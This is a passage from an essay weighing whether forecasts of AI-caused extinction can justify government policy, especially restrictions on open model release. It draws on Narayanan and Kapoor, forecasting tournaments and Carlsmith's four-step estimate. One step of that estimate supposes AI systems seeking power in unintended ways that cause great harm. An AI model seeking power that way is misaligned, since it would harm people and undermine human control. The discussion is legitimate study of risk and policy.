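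Narayanan and Kapoor start from the view that, to be legitimate, a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a state that wants to stop companies from releasing AI models openly must explain why to those who would lose by it. A forecast of 10% is not enough unless the forecaster can justify the number. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise three ways to do this: counting similar past cases, calculating from a reliable theory, or relying on the forecaster's own judgement. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

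An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which records it uses. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophe has no similar past cases, because animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped run both of the institute's studies, has argued that even the collapse of the Soviet Union belonged to a wider class of events that forecasters could have learned from.

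Tetlock's reply is more convincing for parts of the question than for the whole. There are precedents for how fast test scores rise and how governments regulate new technologies. But Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right about the overall probability of catastrophe, because the sceptics and the concerned participants each had a precedent for it and their estimates still differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

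**No validated model.** Theory can replace past cases when the system is simple enough. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of asteroids, whose paths follow known physics. No comparable theory describes how an advanced AI or a society would behave. People have tried to build one from a chain of steps, as the reactor engineers did. Hadshar quotes an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for the period to 2070:

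1. Developers will be able to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act towards goals, at an affordable cost (65%).
2. They will have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems will seek power in ways that do great harm, such as more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).

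Each percentage is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so the chance that all four happen is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65, or about 14%. Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe, which requires further steps.

Multiplying the four judgements shows a critic which step to dispute, though it does not turn them into a validated model, as Narayanan and Kapoor would rightly insist. A critic who puts the third step at 4% instead of 40% gets 1.4% overall instead of 14%. The critic and the original forecaster can then argue about how hard it is to build safe systems, which researchers can study. That is a good reason to publish the chain, but it does not justify a government relying on the 14%.

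**Skill on rare events can't be measured.** People may trust a forecaster who can't fully explain a number if that forecaster has often been right. Nobody can have such a record on extinction, and if it happened, almost nobody would be left to check the forecasts. Suppose an observer trusts the superforecasters and the AI experts equally, and AI has not caused extinction by 2100. The superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts gave it 97%, so the observer's confidence in the superforecasters should rise only from 50% to 50.7%, which would not settle who had been right.

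Supporters of forecasting largely accept this. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledged in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests suit existential risk poorly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, by a writer who usually believes aggregate forecasts, concludes that none of those for existential risk look reliable. Good forecasters also disagree with each other. A reply to the post that misquoted the tournament points to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, whose estimates of AI risk were much higher than the superforecasters'. The best available substitutes for long-run accuracy are reciprocal scores and short-run accuracy. In the tournament, reciprocal scores favoured low estimates, possibly for social reasons, while short-run accuracy favoured neither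 side.

The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments can't avoid using probabilities, even if most of their argument is right. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that officials who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. A government that permits the open release of AI models because it considers disaster far-fetched is acting on a low probability, and that probability has no reference class, model or track record behind it either. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, which is surely sensible, but only because everyone involved thinks one is extremely unlikely.

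Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a state owes people a justification for restricting them, but usually not for leaving them alone. Whether this holds when an activity might kill people who never agreed to it is a question of political philosophy that better forecasts won't resolve. They also admit the main difficulty with waiting for concrete evidence, which is that it may come too late.

Some policies make sense whichever risk estimate is right. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance should lead to the same response, because both are far too high. After the tournament, both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the main threats to humanity. Based on that agreement, a government could fund safety research or require testing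 without choosing between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%. A ban on open models is harder to justify without settling the estimate, because it would place a heavy burden on particular people, and someone who accepts the ban at a risk of 20% might reasonably reject it at 0.1%.
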